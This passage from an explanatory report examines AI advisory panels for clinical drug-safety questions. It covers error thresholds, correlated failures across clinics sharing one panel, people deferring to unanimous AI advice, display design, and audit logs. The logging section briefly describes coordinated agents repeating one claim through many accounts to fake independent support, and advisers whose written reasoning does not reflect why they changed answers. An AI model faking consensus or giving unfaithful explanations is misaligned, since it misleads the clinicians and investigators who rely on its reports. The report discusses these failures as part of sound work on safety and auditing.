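Even a protocol that refers doubtful cases to a person will sometimes give a wrong answer. The harm from these errors depends on their direction and on whether anybody notices them in time.

### When the more accurate protocol does more harm

Suppose again that a wrong "safe" is ten times as bad as a wrong "unsafe", and that a review counts as a loss of 0.3. A panel answers 1,000 drug questions, and 200 of the combinations are unsafe. The panel gives each combination a probability of being unsafe, and these probabilities match how often the combinations are unsafe. The hospital has to choose a threshold. The figures below are invented.

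| Rule, by probability of "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | Reviews | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "safe" below 50% | 50 | 10 | 0 | 94% | 510 |
| Answer "safe" below 9% | 10 | 110 | 0 | 88% | 210 |
| Answer "safe" below 3% and "unsafe" above 70%, review the rest | 4 | 6 | 250 | 99% | 121 |

Without reviews, the 50% threshold is six points more accurate than the 9% threshold but more than twice as harmful, because it approves 50 dangerous combinations instead of 10. The 50% threshold would be better only if a wrong "safe" were less than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong "unsafe".

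The 9% threshold is right only when a wrong "safe" is ten times as bad as a wrong "unsafe". If it is L times as bad, the panel should answer "safe" only when the probability of "unsafe" is below 1/(L + 1), which is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 1% when L is 100. If a review is available at a loss of 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.3/L.

The same thresholds determine how large a majority for "safe" has to be. Suppose five independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. At a ratio of ten, a four-to-one vote is enough, because it is wrong only 1.5% of the time. At a ratio of a hundred, the vote has to be unanimous. But if the advisers share a common source for half of the questions, 15% of their unanimous answers are wrong, so even five votes for "safe" don't meet the 9% threshold for a ratio of ten.

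The loss of 121 in the table is also correct only if the reviewer is always right. The 250 reviewed cases include 52 unsafe combinations. If the reviewer wrongly approved nine of them, the loss would rise to 211, and the hospital would do slightly better with the 9% threshold and no reviews.

One AI system can diagnose more accurately than another and still give potentially harmful answers more often. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 100 written cases to councils of four models. The models answered separately and ranked one another's anonymous answers, and then a chair model wrote the final answer. A council of fast, cheaper models diagnosed 96% of cases correctly, but 16% of its answers were potentially harmful. A council of flagship models diagnosed 95% correctly, and 10% of its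 answers were potentially harmful.

The two councils are about equally accurate, differing by one case. But the fast council misdiagnosed only four cases, so at least 12 of its 16 harmful answers came with a correct diagnosis, and scoring only the diagnosis would miss them. Both councils gave harmful answers less often than their members did on average, though one member of the fast council, GPT-5.2, gave them less often on its own (9%) than the council did. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed only moderately with a second AI grader about which ones were harmful.

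A stricter threshold also discards good advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on cases in which a clinician's notes contained harmful suggestions. Keeping only the recommendations a model repeated in most of its runs cut the potentially fatal ones from 32.1% to 5.3%, but retained only 73.1% of the helpful steps experts had supplied.

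Missing advice can also be dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Advice from individual AI systems risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The weight of 1 for a wrong "unsafe" is therefore appropriate only when the doctor has another good drug to prescribe. If the alternative is no treatment, the weight should be higher and the threshold for "safe" less strict.

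### A thousand clinics and one panel

An average error rate doesn't show how many institutions fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask about the same two drugs on the same day, and each clinic's system has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten clinics will get a wrong answer, and there will almost never be more than 20. If all the clinics use one shared panel that gives everyone the same answer, usually none will get a wrong answer, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will.

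| Arrangement | Average number wrong | Chance that no clinic is wrong | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Four independent panels, 250 clinics each | 10 | 96.1% | 0.000001% |
| One shared panel | 10 | 99% | 1% |

If each error does the same damage whatever happens elsewhere, the three arrangements are equally harmful on average. But damage often grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose each wrong answer injures one patient, and the region's hospitals can treat 50 of them at once. Independent errors would stay far below that limit. A failure of the shared panel would leave 950 patients without treatment. Since the chance of that failure is 1%, the average is 9.5 untreated patients per question.

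Joint failures are also harder to anticipate. Over 100 different questions, independent systems would make about 1,000 errors, more than enough to measure the error rate. The shared panel has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making no errors on those questions, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is reliable. When the panel is wrong, a doctor who asks a neighbouring clinic for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer. One advantage of the shared panel is that a single correction fixes it for everyone.

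Splitting the clinics among four panels raises the chance of at least one failure to 3.9%, but limits most failures to 250 clinics. The split helps less if the panels run on similar models, and even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. A shared panel can still be the better choice if it is much more accurate. With an error rate of 0.2%, it would cut the average number of clinics given a wrong answer from ten to two, with a 0.2% chance that every clinic gets one.

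These figures are calculated rather than observed. Real clinics have different patients and phrase their questions differently, so a shared panel would seldom fail at all of them at once. However, a single clinic cannot measure this risk from its own records, because its error rate is 1% in every row of the table.

### Do people notice when the panel is wrong?

A doctor who makes the final decision protects the patient only if the doctor overrules the panel in the right cases. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from several AI systems. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases from one of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again.

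Participants first gave their own answer, then read the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. The advisers were simple decision trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. On their own, participants were right 64% of the time.

Three advisers led to better final answers than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no reliable difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

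The advisers' level of agreement mattered more than the number of advisers. The table covers panels of three in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| Task | Kept a right answer: panel unanimous | Kept a right answer: one adviser dissents | Adopted the panel's right answer: panel unanimous | Adopted the panel's right answer: one adviser dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
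| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When the panel was unanimous and wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 58% to 79% of cases, compared with 25% to 40% when there was one dissenter. But the dissenter also made people reject good advice, the same trade-off that Hussain and Nielbo found among language models. After an initial disagreement, a visible dissenter made people more independent but not more accurate. Their final answers were right 47% to 51% of the time with a split panel and 53% to 57% with a unanimous one.

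Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the dissent at random, which weakens the comparison. The advisers disagreed where the decision trees happened to differ, and those cases may have been harder. In panels of five, people's accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Three-to-two splits also tended to lower their confidence. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance on average.

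The participants gave way even though they had already recorded their own answers, so asking a doctor to commit to a judgement first may not be enough protection. Doctors might hold out better than crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, but they can also leave out good advice. In a randomised trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI tools. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians often left out the model's good recommendations. Adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either the physicians or the model achieved.

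### What to show the doctor

Suppose the five advisers in the drug case split three to two for "safe". The hospital could show the doctor this result in several ways.

| Display | What the doctor reads | What the doctor can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | "Safe" | That two advisers objected |
| Vote count | "Safe 3, unsafe 2" | Why they disagree, and whether the votes are independent |
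| Reasons for each side | "Safe: no known interaction at ordinary doses. Unsafe: laboratory results show weak kidneys." | How reliable each side has been |

Only the reasons give the doctor something to check. But a fluent wrong argument can look as solid as a right one, and giving both sides equal space can make a baseless objection look like a serious dispute. Tsuchiya and Baba always showed each adviser's prediction with its explanation, so their results can't separate the effect of a count from the effect of reasons. A better test would show doctors the same panel's answers in all three forms, assigned at random, and record how many dangerous combinations they approve and how many safe ones they refuse.

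Until someone runs such a test, the safest display probably shows the advisers' separate first votes, the main reason on each side, and a link to the document supporting each reason. The link matters most in the drug case, because the doctor can check a laboratory report in seconds.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. According to CIOL, a technology news site, it sends a question to three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model then writes a single answer that marks where the three agree and differ. In this report's terms, this is one-shot pooling with a synthesising model.

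Microsoft Copilot's research tool has a similar feature. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes how an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. According to Microsoft's help page, users keep both full reports, so they can check the summary against the originals, though they also have much more to read.

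CIOL presents agreement among the models as a sign that users can move faster, but cites no accuracy test of Perplexity's Model Council. That advice is risky without such a test, because in the Russian study of health claims, the shared verdict of three strong models was right only 69% of the time. Microsoft reports a gain of 7.0 points on a benchmark of research tasks, but it ran the test itself, and the gain was for a different feature, in which one model reviews another's draft. For either product, the most useful figure would be how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

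### What the risk frameworks recommend

In a 2025 Gradient Institute report on such systems, written with support from the Australian government, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to test in stages, starting with simulations and exposing real people to possible harm only gradually. Because no single test of a language model is fully trustworthy, they recommend combining simulations, records from actual use, comparison with a suitable baseline, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They leave each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable and how to treat them.

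The second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may agree on rules for a shared environment, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The setting determines which controls are available and who can apply them. A hospital that runs all five advisers can change their prompts, restrict what they read or switch them off. If other companies run some of the advisers, the hospital needs an agreement that requires those companies to report changes and errors.

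This scheme concerns failures that arise when agents interact, so it doesn't easily cover a thousand clinics that separately buy the same panel. The clinics' systems may fail together without ever exchanging a message. The vendor could detect this risk, and so could a regulator that collected error reports from many clinics.

The controls that experiments directly support are narrower than the frameworks' advice. They include Mao and colleagues' arbiter, which decides before it reads the discussion, and Xie and colleagues' program for checking claims, though both worked under favourable test conditions. An AI reviewer can also help, but Wu and colleagues found that teams of frontier models reduced potential harm only when a strong model gave the final answer. Teams that combined models from several companies also did better than models from one company reviewing their own work. Staged testing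 and red teaming can show which of these controls a hospital needs, but the tests alone don't make the panel safer.

### What the log must keep

When a patient is injured, the hospital has to find out where the wrong answer came from, and a transcript of the final round won't be enough. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system link every claim to its source, to the adviser's position before and after each change, and to whatever prompted the change, such as a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from a peer. In the drug case, a log would need at least the following.

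| Record | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The exact question and the documents each adviser received | Whether anyone except D had the laboratory result |
| Each model's version, settings and instructions | Whether other clinics used the same panel |
| Separate first answers, with probabilities and reasons | Whether the error was there before the discussion |
| Every message, with its sender, its readers and its time | Who could have passed the error to whom |
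| Every change of answer, and what the adviser had just read | When D gave up "unsafe" |
| The source of each factual claim | Whether three votes rest on one outdated drug label |
| The mediator's choices, the threshold and the stopping rule | Whether the protocol ended too early or left out D's evidence |
| What the doctor saw, what the doctor decided and what happened to the patient | Whether the display hid the warning, or the doctor overrode it |

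The source of each claim is especially important because agreement is easy to fake. Li and colleagues warn that a coordinated group of agents can repeat one claim through many accounts until it seems to have independent support. Honest advisers that all read the same label also seem to support a claim independently, though they don't intend to mislead.

A log records what an adviser read before it changed its answer, but doesn't show whether the reading caused the change. Batra and colleagues found that the switch often comes before the written reasoning, so the adviser's own explanation is weak evidence. An investigator can test the cause by rerunning the discussion with one message removed. If D switches to "safe" in 17 of 20 runs with B's message and in 3 of 20 without it, B's message probably caused the switch.

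Such a test needs many runs, because commercial models can give different answers to identical text. It also needs the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time anyone notices the injury. A hospital should agree with the vendor in advance how long old versions will stay available. The contract should also require the vendor to warn every other clinic using the same version as soon as one reports an error.
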